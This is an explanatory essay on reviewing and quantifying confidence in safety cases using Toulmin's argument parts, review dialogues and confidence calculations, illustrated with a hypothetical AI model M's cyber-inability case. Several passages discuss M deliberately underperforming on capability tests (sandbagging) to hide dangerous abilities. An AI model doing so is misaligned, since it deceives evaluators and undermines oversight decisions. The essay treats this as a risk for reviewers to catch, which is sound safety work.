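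The reviewer also has to audit the evidence. If the case claims that the developer has dealt with every hazard in the hazard log, the reviewer should read the log to verify this. The reviewer should also ask who produced the evidence, whether competent people checked it, and how many mistakes have turned up so far.

The hardest task is to think of facts the case leaves out. The working group gives the example of a driver travelling at 80 mph, who must be breaking the speed limit unless the road is private. Thinking of such exceptions takes knowledge of the subject, and a determined reviewer can always come up with another. The working group advises using "some judgement" but offers no rule for when to stop.

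When reporting a problem, the reviewer should be specific. A developer can do more with "lack of coverage" than with "insufficient argument".

Kelly's procedure suits internal and external reviewers, and the working group would like both to start early. But an authority that will later have to approve the system is often unwilling to accept an unfinished argument. At that stage, a developer can usually get no more than a statement that the authority sees no serious flaws so far.

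### Review as a dialogue

Kelly's procedure covers what the reviewer should look for in much more detail than how the developer must reply. *Computer-assisted safety argument review*, which describes software built at York, sets out rules for both the reviewer and the developer. Its safety argument review model (SARM) treats a review as a dialogue in which the developer proposes an argument in GSN and the reviewer responds with a limited set of moves.

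| Reviewer's move | Example for model M | Replies open to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | Why does a score below the apprentices' show that M cannot help a beginner? | A justification, another claim or withdrawal |
| Question | Is it the case that M had current tools? | Yes, no or withdrawal |
| Query | Please clarify "significant help". | A claim, context or an assumption |
| Counter-argument | Beginners with M broke into more machines than beginners without it. | A defence of the claim or withdrawal |
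| Resolution demand | One claim gives M internet access and another denies it. Please resolve this. | Withdrawal of either claim, or an explanation |
| Comment | The baseline needs a fuller description. | A new or revised element, or a comment |

The developer has to respond to every move the reviewer makes before handing the argument back, and every branch of the argument must still end in evidence. The exchange continues until the reviewer accepts or rejects the argument or the developer withdraws it. Admitting that one doesn't know counts as withdrawal. The software keeps each exchange as a thread, so people can later trace how a disputed claim survived.

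The rules protect some parts of an argument more than others. A reviewer can challenge a claim, a strategy, a piece of evidence or the link between two elements, but can only question, query or comment on a justification or an assumption. In the GSN version of M's argument, the warrant, "The suite represents the skills an attack needs", was in a justification box. A reviewer who follows the rules can ask whether this is true, and the developer can simply answer "yes", whereas a challenge would have required a reason. The reviewer can get round this by challenging the link between the goals, but first has to realise that the doubt is about that link.

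The evaluation of the software was very small. Two safety engineers each spent about an hour on set tasks with the latest version, and both liked it. Two specialists in human–computer interaction gave it an average of 4.3 out of 5 for usability. Nobody measured whether reviewers found more faults when they used it. According to the paper, the model cannot guarantee good criticism, which depends largely on the participants' "strategic wisdom".

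### Toulmin's parts as a test for regulators

Neither Kelly's procedure nor SARM requires the reviewer to use Toulmin's six parts. Conlin, Brabazon and Lee (2003), in their chemical engineering symposium paper *Exploring the Role and Content of the Safety Case*, wanted regulators of chemical plants and other hazardous sites to use them. They complained that operators described their safety arrangements at length but seldom argued that these were suitable.

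A typical operator would probably adapt its safety management system from an international standard and then describe it. The implied argument is that the system must be good because it comes from that standard. In Toulmin's terms, the description provides grounds, but the warrant is unstated and has no backing. A reviewer would want to know why the system suits this particular plant.

Conlin and colleagues follow a later textbook by Toulmin and his co-authors, in which a sound argument needs a claim, grounds, a warrant and backing, and a strong one also needs a qualifier and rebuttals. Conlin and colleagues give the regulator the jobs of validation and verification. *Validation* means judging whether the parts are complete and strong enough to support the claim. *Verification* means checking the data and confirming, on site, that people do what the safety case says they do. The regulator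 can also consider how the operator wrote the case, for example whether the writers were in a rush or had little contact with the plant.

Conlin and colleagues think rebuttals should cover more than technical faults. They would expect an operator to answer the question "Wouldn't a different model of safety management be better here?" Experts disagree about how organisations stay safe, yet Conlin and colleagues say that one could read a great many safety cases without learning of the dispute.

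In discussing the qualifier, they also ask whether regulations should require proof beyond all possible doubt, beyond reasonable doubt or on the balance of probabilities, which the operator cannot settle alone. Without an agreed standard, a reviewer can say that an argument is fairly strong but not whether it is strong enough.

This was a proposal, and Conlin and colleagues report no trial of it by a regulator. They also note that researchers at York had tried to build safety arguments out of small Toulmin-style arguments, found the model too restrictive for real safety cases, and turned to a goal-based notation. Conlin and colleagues still thought Toulmin's model worth using, but they didn't want official guidance to include detailed example arguments because they feared operators would copy them and produce formulaic safety cases.

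### Whether a part is there and whether it is good

Conlin and colleagues' validation covers both completeness and strength, but a reviewer can check completeness without ever assessing strength. *A Primer on Argument Assessment* (Holloway and Wasson, 2021) separates the two. The reviewer starts with seven questions about form, such as whether the author has stated any reasoning and whether the conclusion is a statement that could be true or false. Holloway and Wasson say the answers should not vary between assessors.

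Even these questions can require judgement. One of their exercises is the argument that Socrates is mortal, with "AAA-1 syllogism" given as the reasoning. The model answer is that its form may or may not be proper, since readers who haven't studied logic would need the term explained.

The reviewer then asks whether the premises are believable and relevant, whether the reasoning is relevant and consistent with current knowledge, and whether the whole argument gives as much confidence as the decision requires. Holloway and Wasson think it is feasible to write objective criteria for believability but not for relevance. For example, a premise may count as believable because people in the field accept it, because suitable documents support it, or because everyone with a stake in the case has agreed to assume it.

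For longer arguments, they also have the reviewer provisionally accept any premise that has its own supporting argument while assessing a step, and examine that supporting argument separately. This keeps the reviewer from mistaking a doubt about the evidence for a doubt about the reasoning. With M, the reviewer would ask, "If M really is worse than an apprentice, does it follow that M can't help a beginner?" before asking whether M really is worse.

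The table below combines the questions from these procedures and arranges them by Toulmin's parts.

| Part | Is it there? | Is it good enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Is there one definite statement, with its terms defined? | Is it the claim that the decision depends on, or a narrower one? |
| Grounds | Does the evidence exist, in the right version? | Is it trustworthy, and does it make the claim more likely? |
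| Warrant | Has the author written down why the grounds support the claim? | Could the grounds be true and the claim false? |
| Backing | Does the author offer any support for the warrant? | Does that support apply to this system, these tests and these conditions? |
| Qualifier | Does the author state how sure they are, and under what conditions? | Does the argument justify that much confidence, and is it enough for the decision? |
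| Rebuttal | Does the author list exceptions and respond to them? | Are the responses convincing, and what would an expert add to the list? |

Someone who knows little about cyber security could answer most of the questions in the middle column about M. The questions in the right column require an expert, and experts may disagree about the answers.

A table like this can become a checklist. Holloway and Wasson wrote questions instead of criteria partly because they suspected criteria would encourage a "checklist mentality". They admit that this is an intuition with no empirical basis, and they don't claim that anyone has used their method as it stands on a real project.

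### A full pass over model M

Suppose M's developer submits the six-part argument. Every part is filled in, so the argument passes a completeness check. The reviewer then asks for the supporting documents.

The **claim** is that M cannot give significant help to unskilled cyber attackers. The reviewer asks the developer to define "significant", the only vague word in the claim. The developer replies that help is significant if it doubles a beginner's chance of success. That may not be the right threshold, but the reviewer and the company's board can now discuss it.

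The **grounds** are sound. The test report exists, it covers the version of M that the company wants to release, and its scores match those in the safety case. The reviewer notes that the developer's own staff ran the tests.

The developer's **warrant** is that the suite represents the skills an attack needs. The reviewer records that the step from apprentices to beginners still lacks a warrant, then continues because the stated warrant also needs checking.

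The reviewer reads the **backing**, a study that compared tasks with real attacks. The study is careful and its authors are well qualified, but it covered day-long exercises in which people broke into a small office network, whereas M's suite consists of short puzzles, each with one deliberate flaw in one program. The study supports the statement that the exercises represent the skills an attack needs, but the developer has used it to support the same statement about the puzzles.

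The difference matters because an attacker also needs skills that the puzzles don't test. M could fail most of the puzzles and still write an email that tricks an employee into giving a beginner a password. In Kelly's terms, this is a problem of relevance. According to the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), authors should justify any difference between the basis of their evidence and the context of their claim, but M's developer hasn't mentioned the difference.

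The developer may reply that people who do well at the puzzles also do well in the exercises, so the puzzles are a reasonable substitute. The developer would then need evidence that this also holds for AI models, whose strengths may not correlate in the same way as people's.

The **qualifier** is "very probably, for four months, with current tools". The warrant has lost its backing, so it can't support "very probably" for now. Even if the developer repairs it, somebody must decide whether "very probably" is enough. Holloway and Wasson illustrate this with Jeremiah, who picks a number from 1 to 20. If we know only that he followed the instructions, we can conclude that he picked a number below 12 when the standard is "more likely than not", since 11 of the 20 numbers are below 12, but not when the standard is "beyond reasonable doubt".

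The developer lists two **rebuttals**. The qualifier partly addresses one, that better tools would raise M's score, but the developer has not responded to the other, that M underperformed on purpose. The problem with the backing suggests a third rebuttal that the developer missed, which is that M may help with parts of an attack that the suite doesn't test.

A completeness check would produce the entry "Backing: present". A reviewer who has judged the backing could instead write:

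- **Part:** Backing for "The suite represents the skills an attack needs."
- **Present:** Yes, one study.
- **Judgement:** Not accepted, for lack of relevance. The study covers day-long network exercises, and the suite consists of short puzzles.
- **Effect:** The warrant has no support, so the claim is unsupported.
- **What would resolve it:** A comparison of the puzzles with real attacks, or tests of M on the exercises.
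- **Developer's reply:** Awaited.

Kelly's last stage requires this sort of judgement, as do Conlin and colleagues' validation and most of Holloway and Wasson's questions. SARM allows it but doesn't require it, because although the developer has to answer every criticism, the reviewer doesn't have to make any and can accept an element in the software without giving a reason. It would be better to record reasons for acceptance too, to show that the reviewer had read the study.

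Language models could do some of this work. Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into formal rules and used them to prompt four models, all released by spring 2025, to review assurance cases written in GSN. The models found and described some real problems, but they sometimes made things up, and many of their comments were too generic to help a developer much. Newer models may well do better. But no reviewer, human or machine, could find the fault in M's backing from the diagram alone, because finding it requires comparing the study with the test suite. An external reviewer therefore needs access to both.

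## Turning judgements about the parts into confidence in the claim

The reviewer of model M now has findings about every part of the argument, but the company's board has a single decision to make and will want to know how confident it can be in the claim. Somebody has to combine the findings, by judgement or by calculation.

Words such as "very probably" can be misunderstood. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, recall that people planning the Bay of Pigs invasion understood "fair chance" in different ways. But they also recall the Challenger space shuttle, where managers relied on calculated risks while engineers had serious doubts about the rocket seals in cold weather. A calculation is useful to the board only if its members can tell what went into it.

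### Grading the parts

Cyra and Górski's grading method for Trust-IT is called Visual Assessment of Arguments. The reviewer grades each fact, each assumption, and each warrant that has no argument beneath it, and the software calculates the other grades.

A reviewer grades a statement on two scales. On the *decision* scale, the reviewer calls it acceptable, tolerable, opposable or rejectable, depending on how the evidence for it compares with the evidence against it. The *confidence* scale measures how much evidence is still missing. Its six levels are "for sure", very high, high, low and very low confidence, and "lack of confidence".

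Suppose the statement is that M performed as well as it could on the tests. The reviewer finds about twice as much evidence for this as against it, but would like to see a good deal more. The reviewer might grade the statement "with high confidence tolerable". In Cyra and Górski's example of "for sure tolerable", a warrant relies on a list of the channels that supply information to a health system. The assessor is certain about the list because a formal review produced it, but the argument leaves out a few minor channels, so the assessor is sure that the warrant is slightly flawed.

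When there is no evidence, the reviewer's choice among the four decisions makes no difference, so they merge into one grade, "lack of confidence". This turns the grid of grades into a triangle, and the reviewer can drag a marker around it on the screen.

To calculate with the grades, Cyra and Górski first space them evenly between 0 and 1. "Tolerable" becomes a decision value (Dec) of 2/3, and "high confidence" a confidence value (Conf) of 0.6. They then convert these into two quantities from Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence. *Belief* (Bel) is the amount of support the evidence gives the statement directly. *Plausibility* (Pl) is the highest that belief could rise if new evidence came in. The two scales are related to them as follows:

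Conf = Bel + 1 − Pl

Dec = Bel / Conf

Here 1 − Pl is *disbelief*, the support for the statement being false, and Pl − Bel is *uncertainty*. Belief, disbelief and uncertainty add up to 1. Confidence is belief plus disbelief, and the decision value is belief divided by confidence. When confidence is 0, Cyra and Górski set the decision value to 1 by convention. For M's effort on the tests, belief is 0.4, disbelief 0.2 and uncertainty 0.4, so plausibility is 0.8.

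A single probability would combine two kinds of doubt, uncertainty and disbelief. M's developer should run more tests if the doubt is mostly uncertainty, but if it is mostly disbelief, more tests will probably reduce confidence in the claim.

### Four rules for combining the grades

The rule for combining grades depends on how a false premise affects the claim. An argument is *necessary and sufficient* if a false premise makes the claim false, and *sufficient* if a false premise only removes the argument's support for the claim. Cyra and Górski divide the remaining arguments into two types, in both of which the claim keeps some support. In a *complementary* argument, each premise covers part of the claim, as when a dentist and an eye specialist examine different parts of a patient. In an *alternative* argument, separate arguments each support the whole claim, such as the patient's obvious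 fitness and a full set of medical examinations.

The table below gives the rules for two premises or two alternative arguments. In the first three rows, *w* is the warrant, *a* and *b* are the premises, and *j* and *k* are their weights. In the last row, B, D and U are the belief, disbelief and uncertainty from each argument.

| Type | Belief in the claim | Plausibility of the claim |
|---|---|---|
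| Necessary and sufficient | Bel(w) × Bel(a) × Bel(b) | 1 − Bel(w) × [1 − Pl(a) × Pl(b)] |
| Sufficient | Bel(w) × Bel(a) × Bel(b) | 1 |
| Complementary | Bel(w) × [j Bel(a) + k Bel(b)] / (j + k) | 1 − Bel(w) × {1 − [j Pl(a) + k Pl(b)] / (j + k)} |
| Alternative | B₁B₂ + B₁U₂ + U₁B₂ | 1 − (D₁D₂ + D₁U₂ + U₁D₂) |

Suppose M's developer has repaired the backing and the reviewer's belief in the warrant is now 0.8. The reviewer also has a belief of 0.9 in each of the two premises, that M scored below the apprentices and that M performed as well as it could, with no evidence against either. If both premises are necessary, belief in the claim is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.648. If they are complementary and have equal weights, it is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Few boards would change their decision because of this difference.

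Then someone finds signs that M underperformed on purpose. Belief in the second premise drops to 0.2, and the other 0.8 becomes disbelief.

| Type the developer chose | Belief before | Belief after | Grade after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary and sufficient | 0.648 | 0.144 | With very high confidence opposable |
| Sufficient | 0.648 | 0.144 | With very low confidence acceptable |
| Complementary | 0.72 | 0.44 | With very high confidence tolerable |

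(These grades assume even spacing. Cyra and Górski adjust the spacing with scaling functions that they fitted to students' answers in an experiment, so their software might choose slightly different words.)

The reviewer's judgements are the same in every row, yet the verdicts range from opposing the claim to tolerating it. "Sufficient" is the right type for M, because a deliberately low score is little evidence either way. The odd-sounding grade for this type means that there is hardly any support for the claim and none for its opposite. "Complementary" produces the best-looking result but is clearly wrong, since the scores are very weak evidence if M was hiding its abilities.

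In this method, the developer chooses the type and sets the weights, so an outside reviewer should check the type before grading anything. The reviewer can do this by asking, for each premise, "If this were false, what would we still know?"

The fourth rule is also easy to misuse. If the developer presented the two premises as separate arguments for the whole claim, each with its own warrant at 0.8, each argument would give a belief of 0.72 and together they would give 0.92. The combined figure is reasonable only if the arguments are independent. If two arguments directly contradict each other and the reviewer is sure of both, they cancel out and leave only uncertainty.

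The first three rules use belief in the warrant and ignore disbelief in it. If everyone knows a warrant is wrong, the claim therefore gets "lack of confidence" whatever M's scores were, just as it would if nobody had examined the warrant.

### Long chains of reasoning

When beliefs are multiplied, each uncertain step lowers confidence in the claim. If the evidence is certain but the argument reaches its top claim through five successive warrants, each with a belief of 0.9, belief in the claim is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. A reviewer can therefore be fairly confident in every step but put the claim at not far above even odds.

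This isn't necessarily a mistake. If each step independently has one chance in ten of failing, about four in ten such chains will contain a failure. But the number also depends on how finely the author divides the argument. At 0.9 a step, the two-step CAE version of M's argument scores 0.81 and a careless one-step version scores 0.9, even though the two-step version exposed the gap between apprentices and beginners. A good reviewer would give the combined step a lower grade, but only after noticing the gap, which is hard to see when the steps are combined.

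Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier calculations for Assurance 2.0 had a similar problem. One multiplied together the confidence in each subclaim. The other, the *sum of doubts*, subtracted each confidence from 1 and added the results, so five doubts of 0.1 gave a total doubt of 0.5. They no longer recommend either for general use, because confidence in the top claim was always very low and depended little on the argument itself.

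### How well the evidence discriminates

The numbers at the bottom of the argument can also mislead. A developer may think highly of a test because M did well on it, even if a dangerous model would have done equally well. A *confirmation measure* addresses this by comparing how likely the evidence is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby use one due to the statistician I. J. Good:

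log [ P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C) ]

P(E | C) is the probability of seeing evidence E if claim C is true, and P(E | ¬C) is the probability of seeing it if C is false. The log-likelihood ratio is the logarithm of the first divided by the second. It is zero when the evidence is equally likely either way, positive when the evidence supports the claim, and negative when the evidence counts against the claim.

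In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, an engineer tests software using a fallible "oracle", which decides whether each output is right. Correct software passes with a probability of 98.53%, and incorrect software passes with a probability of 33.07%. The ratio of these probabilities is about 3, and its logarithm to base 10 is 0.47. If the engineer first insists on a specification that is easy to test, the probabilities become 99.45% and 13.33%, which raises the ratio to about 7.5 and the logarithm to 0.87. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that the inputs were "plucked from the air", but the comparison shows how the engineer could improve the test.

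The assumptions imply a probability of about 98.5% that the software is correct before anyone tests it. Passing the original test raises that probability to 99.49%. Most of the confidence therefore comes from the assumptions, but a reviewer who saw only the final figure could easily attribute it to the test.

M's low score may also do little to distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. If the most likely ways for M to be dangerous are hiding its abilities or teaching people to do what it cannot do itself, a dangerous M would score low almost as often as a harmless one. The ratio would then be close to 1, and an even lower score would hardly help. A trial comparing beginners with and without M would work better, at least for distinguishing a harmless model from a good teacher.

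Bloomfield and Rushby use the measure to decide whether evidence is good enough to rely on. To calculate further up the argument, they switch to the probability that the claim is true given the evidence.

### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

The most thorough criticism of these calculations is by two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway (2016). *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* covers twelve techniques, including Cyra and Górski's. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the published examples where they could, then looked for variants with implausible results. They found such variants for nine techniques. They could not test the other three this way because they had no suitable worked example to start from.

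Graydon and Holloway tested Cyra and Górski's method on a system with 20 hazards, all of which its makers had to deal with. The imaginary assessor was sure about four, had very high confidence about thirteen and had high confidence about three. The method gave "very low confidence" that the system was safe. Graydon and Holloway had to use Cyra and Górski's own software for this, because the published papers did not include the scaling functions. With evenly spaced grades, the belief would have been about 0.01.

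They call this implausible, though a low figure could be right if the doubts were independent. More worryingly, they also found that when the assessor was certain about 19 hazards but had evidence that the twentieth was not under control, the result was "lack of confidence". A slightly more doubtful version of the first system got the same grade. Cyra and Górski did not set a pass mark, but any pass mark that rejected the system with a known problem would also reject one with ordinary doubts spread over many hazards.

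Averaging causes the opposite problem. Another technique gave a system with 21 hazards a score of 0.801 for the sufficiency of its argument. When Graydon and Holloway supposed that the proof for one hazard was worthless, the score fell only to 0.765, because the other hazards' scores kept the average up. They then relabelled 19 of the hazards as one, without changing the system or its evidence, and reported that the score fell to 0.079. That figure appears to be a slip, since it is the sum of the scores for the three remaining hazards divided by 21 instead of three. Dividing by three gives 0.555, so relabelling still lowers the score a long way, but by much less than they reported.

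One of the twelve techniques rewrites the safety case as a series of Toulmin arguments, then turns each into a network of probabilities. Its published example argues that a system is safe because its makers have eliminated the hazards on a list, and the assessor is 85% confident that the list is complete. When Graydon and Holloway cut that figure to 0.1%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%. Using Toulmin's layout doesn't make the result reliable if the calculation gives so little weight to what the inference depends on.

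In another technique, the assessor answers questions about a hazard log, including whether there is information on staff competence and whether someone other than the author checked the log. Graydon and Holloway imagined two hopelessly incompetent engineers who work independently and have complete personnel records. All the answers are favourable, so the technique gives very high confidence in the log. Like the "Backing: present" entry, this numerical result reflects the fact that information exists, regardless of what it shows.

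Only two of the techniques came with any empirical support. One had Cyra and Górski's student experiment, and the other had a survey of 21 safety experts. Thirteen of the experts agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate and eight had no view either way, but Graydon and Holloway point out that experts' opinions don't measure accuracy.

They conclude that nobody should use such techniques to decide whether a critical system goes into service until there is strong evidence that the results are trustworthy. They suggest checking whether different assessors get similar results from the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system get similar results, and whether systems given higher confidence ratings have fewer accidents. Agreement alone would not be enough, because a method that always returned "medium" would produce perfect agreement.

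### Bloomfield and Rushby's reply

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of the counterexamples should have been rejected before any confidence was calculated. In Assurance 2.0, the reviewer first checks that the argument is logically sound and deals with its defeaters. A case fails at that stage if it has one uncontrolled hazard or if its list of hazards is almost certainly incomplete. They calculate confidence only for arguments that pass this stage.

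They now calculate confidence in a claim differently, by multiplying the combined confidence in its subclaims by confidence in the side-claim. With 90% confidence in the subclaims about the hazards and 85% in the side-claim that the list of hazards is complete, confidence in the claim is 76.5%. It would be close to zero if confidence in the list's completeness were close to zero. The method for combining confidence in the subclaims depends on how they are related. The table uses their example of three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. "Doubt" means 1 minus confidence.

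| How the subclaims are related | Calculation | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and the relation is unknown | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 0.55 |
| All are needed, and they are independent | Product of the confidences | 0.61 |
| Each builds on the one before | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95, where the last two assume that the earlier subclaims hold | 0.76 |
| Each covers a separate part | Average, weighted 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.86 |
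| One covers everything the others cover | The highest confidence | 0.90 |
| Each independently removes doubts about the whole claim | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, as in Cyra and Górski's, the choice of rule can matter more than the grades. Much the same judgements can give a doubt of 45% under one rule and 0.3% under another. As a safeguard, Bloomfield and Rushby require the safety case's author to defend the choice in a side-claim, which a reviewer can dispute. For example, if testing gives 95% confidence in a claim and an independent analysis of the program gives 90%, together they give 99.5%. But if the reviewer is only 90% confident that the testing and the analysis are different enough to be combined this way, confidence in the claim falls to just under 90%, which is lower than for testing alone.

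Bloomfield and Rushby are less convincing on relabelling. Graydon and Holloway average two subclaims at 95% and 50% to get 72.5%, then divide the stronger one into ten parts at 95% each, which raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because each part of a divided test campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole. That may be true of test campaigns, but it is less obvious for hazards. Their own weighted average is a better answer, because the result stays at 72.5% if the ten parts share the weight of the subclaim they replace.

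The reply depends heavily on the first stage. A reviewer has to accept a side-claim as true while being only 85% confident in it, and Bloomfield and Rushby don't say how low that figure may go. They also offer none of the evidence Graydon and Holloway asked for, such as agreement between assessors or fewer accidents. Their reply shows that their method avoids particular absurdities, but not that its numbers are right.

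However, Bloomfield and Rushby don't use the numbers to settle the decision. In 2024 slides on Assurance 2.0, NCC Group, Adelard's parent company, states that the purpose is to "explore assessments and tradeoffs, not deliver verdict". In a 2026 revision of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby still recommend the calculation as an additional tool, after logic and the search for defeaters.

One such use is to ask what happens if the safety case is wrong. If P is confidence in the case, the overall risk is

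P × (risk if the case is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if the case is wrong)

Suppose the chance that M contributes to a serious attack is one in a million if its safety case is right and one in a thousand if it is wrong. With 95% confidence that the case is right, the overall chance is about 51 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% doubt. In this invented example, the board would gain much more from a better argument than from refining the one-in-a-million estimate.

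### Confidence in a frontier AI safety case

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applied the two older Assurance 2.0 calculations to part of an inability argument about cyber attacks, much like M's. That part had only seven components, but with either calculation, 95% confidence in its claim required 99.3% confidence in each component. The researchers thought this would be very hard to achieve, especially for judgements about future events, and a complete safety case would have many more components.

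They also considered a claim that the developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. It had three parts: detecting any novel cyber attack within a day, updating the safety case within five days, and taking the system offline within one more day. Their confidence in these was 48%, 81% and 56%. Multiplying them gives about 22%, while adding up the doubts leaves zero confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby later reworked the example and kept the 22%, because each stage depends on the one before and the estimates already allowed for that. Even 22% is too low to support the claim. The developer would need to improve detection first, and rough estimates are enough to show that.

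The Delphi method asks a panel of experts for separate judgements, which they revise after seeing each other's reasons. The researchers proposed getting estimates from a version in which language models take the experts' place. They say this makes the estimates reproducible and potentially more transparent than human ones. But a reproducible estimate can still be inaccurate, and models with similar training may share blind spots.

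A developer can also raise confidence by claiming less. "M poses no cyber risk" is hard to believe, but "the chance that M causes more than a billion dollars of damage is below 1%" might be easier to support. The second claim includes a probability, and the reviewer's confidence in that claim is another probability. The researchers compare the probability in the claim to a weather forecast and the reviewer's confidence to the forecaster's record. If M's qualifier is just "95%", the board needs to ask which of the two probabilities it is.

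The researchers found it hard to put credible numbers on confidence, but thought that trying to do so improved the safety case. They noted that standards for cars and aircraft software tie the rigour of the safety work to the level of risk, and that frontier AI has no such standard. Even if M's board had a 95% figure it could trust, it would have to decide for itself whether that was enough.

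## Controlled experiments on whether Toulmin templates help readers

The people who proposed the review procedures and confidence calculations mostly did not measure whether reviewers who used them found more faults. A more direct test of Toulmin's layout comes from intelligence analysis, where software developers had begun to build it into analysts' tools. Researchers at MITRE, an American research corporation that works for government agencies, wanted to know whether the layout helped. They searched the literature in 2003 and found only one experiment since 1990 on its value for training, which had found no difference from a control group, so they ran their own experiment.

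### The MITRE experiment

Cheikes, Lehner and colleagues (2004), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Structured Argumentation Using the Toulmin Argument Formalism*, recruited 22 volunteers from their company's intelligence-analysis community. Of the 20 who gave their background, half had worked in intelligence analysis and 16 had a master's degree or doctorate.

Each volunteer read an article of about three pages. Twelve read one arguing that better health care in the United States can also be cheaper, and ten read one arguing that the Saudi monarchy would not survive the next ten years. They rated how far they agreed that the article presented a sound argument, from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree).

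The experimenters had edited both articles to look reasonable but have serious flaws, such as a lack of any rebuttals. They also wrote the Saudi article so that a reader could find the grounds, warrant and other parts of Toulmin's layout fairly easily. The health-care article fitted the layout less neatly.

The volunteers next spent about 24 minutes on a six-page tutorial, which used the example of Harry from Bermuda and included two practice exercises. They then filled in a template for the article they had read, with the claim already in place and blanks for the other five parts. This took 44 minutes on average, after which they rated the article again.

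In the second half of the experiment, 20 of the volunteers each received a template that someone else had filled in for the article they had not read. They rated the argument from the template alone, then read the article and rated the argument again.

| Measure (average on the five-point scale) | Health-care article | Saudi article |
|---|---|---|
| Change in rating after filling in a template | 0.6 points worse | 0.2 points better |
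| "The template was easy to fill in" (1 = strongly agree) | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Rating of someone else's template, compared with the article | 1.2 points worse | 0.2 points worse |
| "Someone else's template was easy to understand" | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| "It accurately reflected the article" | 2.3 | 2.4 |

The health-care and Saudi articles both made flawed arguments, so filling in a template should have made readers more critical of both. It did so only for the health-care article.

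### How much the ratings can tell us

A drop of 0.6 points is about what would result if seven of the twelve readers had lowered their rating by one point and the other five had not changed theirs. The test statistic was t(11) = 1.87, where t is the average change divided by its standard error and 11 is one less than the number of readers. Cheikes and colleagues had predicted that ratings would get worse, so they used a one-tailed test, which counts only changes in the predicted direction. The resulting p-value was just under the usual 0.05 limit.

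A two-tailed test, which also allows for the possibility that templates make readers less critical, would give a p-value of about 0.09. The 95% confidence interval for the change, calculated from the published figures, is roughly −0.1 to 1.3, so the true effect could be zero or could be more than a full point.

Cheikes and colleagues suggest that templates may help most when an argument is poorly organised, because the reader has to do the organising. This is plausible. If it is true, a template would help a safety case reviewer more with a rambling prose document than with a tidy diagram, even if the two arguments were equally bad. But the two articles also differed in subject, length and origin, and each had only about ten readers. The difference between the template's effects on the two articles is also uncertain, with a two-tailed p-value of about 0.06 on the published figures. Cheikes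 and colleagues say that drawing this conclusion with confidence would require more controlled research.

A bigger problem is that every volunteer filled in a template. Those who changed their minds about the health-care article had spent more than an hour on the tutorial and the template since their first rating. They might have become just as critical by spending that hour rereading the article or listing objections to it. They may also have guessed that the experimenters expected a lower rating the second time.

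Cheikes and colleagues considered whether the volunteers had simply been trying to please, and thought it unlikely to matter. One of their reasons was that the company's staff evaluate things for a living and were at least as likely to be too critical as too agreeable. This reason is weak, because overly critical readers would also give lower ratings. The Saudi result is a better reason. Those readers did the same tutorial and exercise, so their ratings should also have fallen if the volunteers had simply been trying to please.

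The ratings also don't show why readers changed their minds, because nobody checked which gaps they had noticed. A reader could have moved from 2 to 3 after spotting the missing rebuttals, or just from being tired of the article.

Readers who found the template harder to fill in tended to change their ratings more (r = 0.42), but the number of parts they wrote, the number of words and the time they took had no clear relation to the change. Cheikes and colleagues infer that hard thinking leads people to reconsider. The cause could also run the other way, since a reader who notices that an argument has no proper warrant will find the "warrant" box hard to fill in. The correlation includes changes in both directions, so it shows that those readers reconsidered, not that their judgment of the argument improved.

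### Twenty-two grounds or one

The volunteers' templates looked very different, even for the same article. The table gives the counts for the ten templates for the Saudi article, which were the more consistent of the two sets.

| Part | Fewest | Median | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | 1 | 7 | 22 |
| Warrants | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Backings | 1 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Rebuttals | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Total words | 98 | 320 | 1,205 |

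Some of this variation may not matter. One person could write a paragraph of evidence as a single item, and another could split it into ten. The longest template described a 1,966-word article in 1,205 words, so its writer was probably copying or paraphrasing much of the text, while whoever wrote the 98-word template was summarising it.

But some of the volunteers probably disagreed about what the parts were. The person who listed only one ground also listed six warrants and six backings, and may have used those labels for facts that others called grounds. Checking this would require comparing the volunteers' labels sentence by sentence, as annotation studies do, because two people could each list five grounds and have none in common.

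The article contained no rebuttals, but the table shows that nine of the ten volunteers wrote at least one, for a total of 22. Their task was to record what the article offered, so these entries are strictly mistakes, though they could also be seen as the exceptions a reviewer should raise when an author has ignored them. Cheikes and colleagues publish the number of rebuttals but not their wording, so we can't tell how many were good criticisms and how many were misreadings.

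Both could cause trouble for a safety case. Suppose a reviewer of model M fills in a template from a developer's prose and writes under "rebuttal" that M may have underperformed on purpose, which the developer never mentioned. A board member who sees only the template could reasonably conclude that the developer had considered this possibility, so the reviewer's criticism would make the safety case look more thorough. To prevent this, the template should record who supplied each entry, and the reviewer should leave blank any part the developer's prose doesn't address.

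### Reading someone else's template

Volunteers rated the health-care argument 1.2 points worse when they had only a template for it than after they had read the article. This effect is the largest in the experiment and statistically the clearest (t(9) = −4.22, p < 0.01, two-tailed). It has two different explanations.

The first explanation is that the templates were poor summaries. Cheikes and colleagues prefer this explanation because readers who found a template harder to understand also tended to rate it further below the article. The correlation was very strong for the health-care templates (r = −0.85). The people who wrote those templates had learned the method about half an hour earlier, so some of them may well have written confusing ones.

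The other explanation is that the templates exposed weaknesses in the argument, and the article's fluent prose then hid them again. In that case the lower rating was the better one. Cheikes and colleagues find this harder to believe, partly because the volunteers read the article immediately after the template, so they had little time to forget any weaknesses they had seen. However, people can be persuaded to stop worrying about a weakness they still remember. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by asking readers at each stage to write down what was wrong with the argument.

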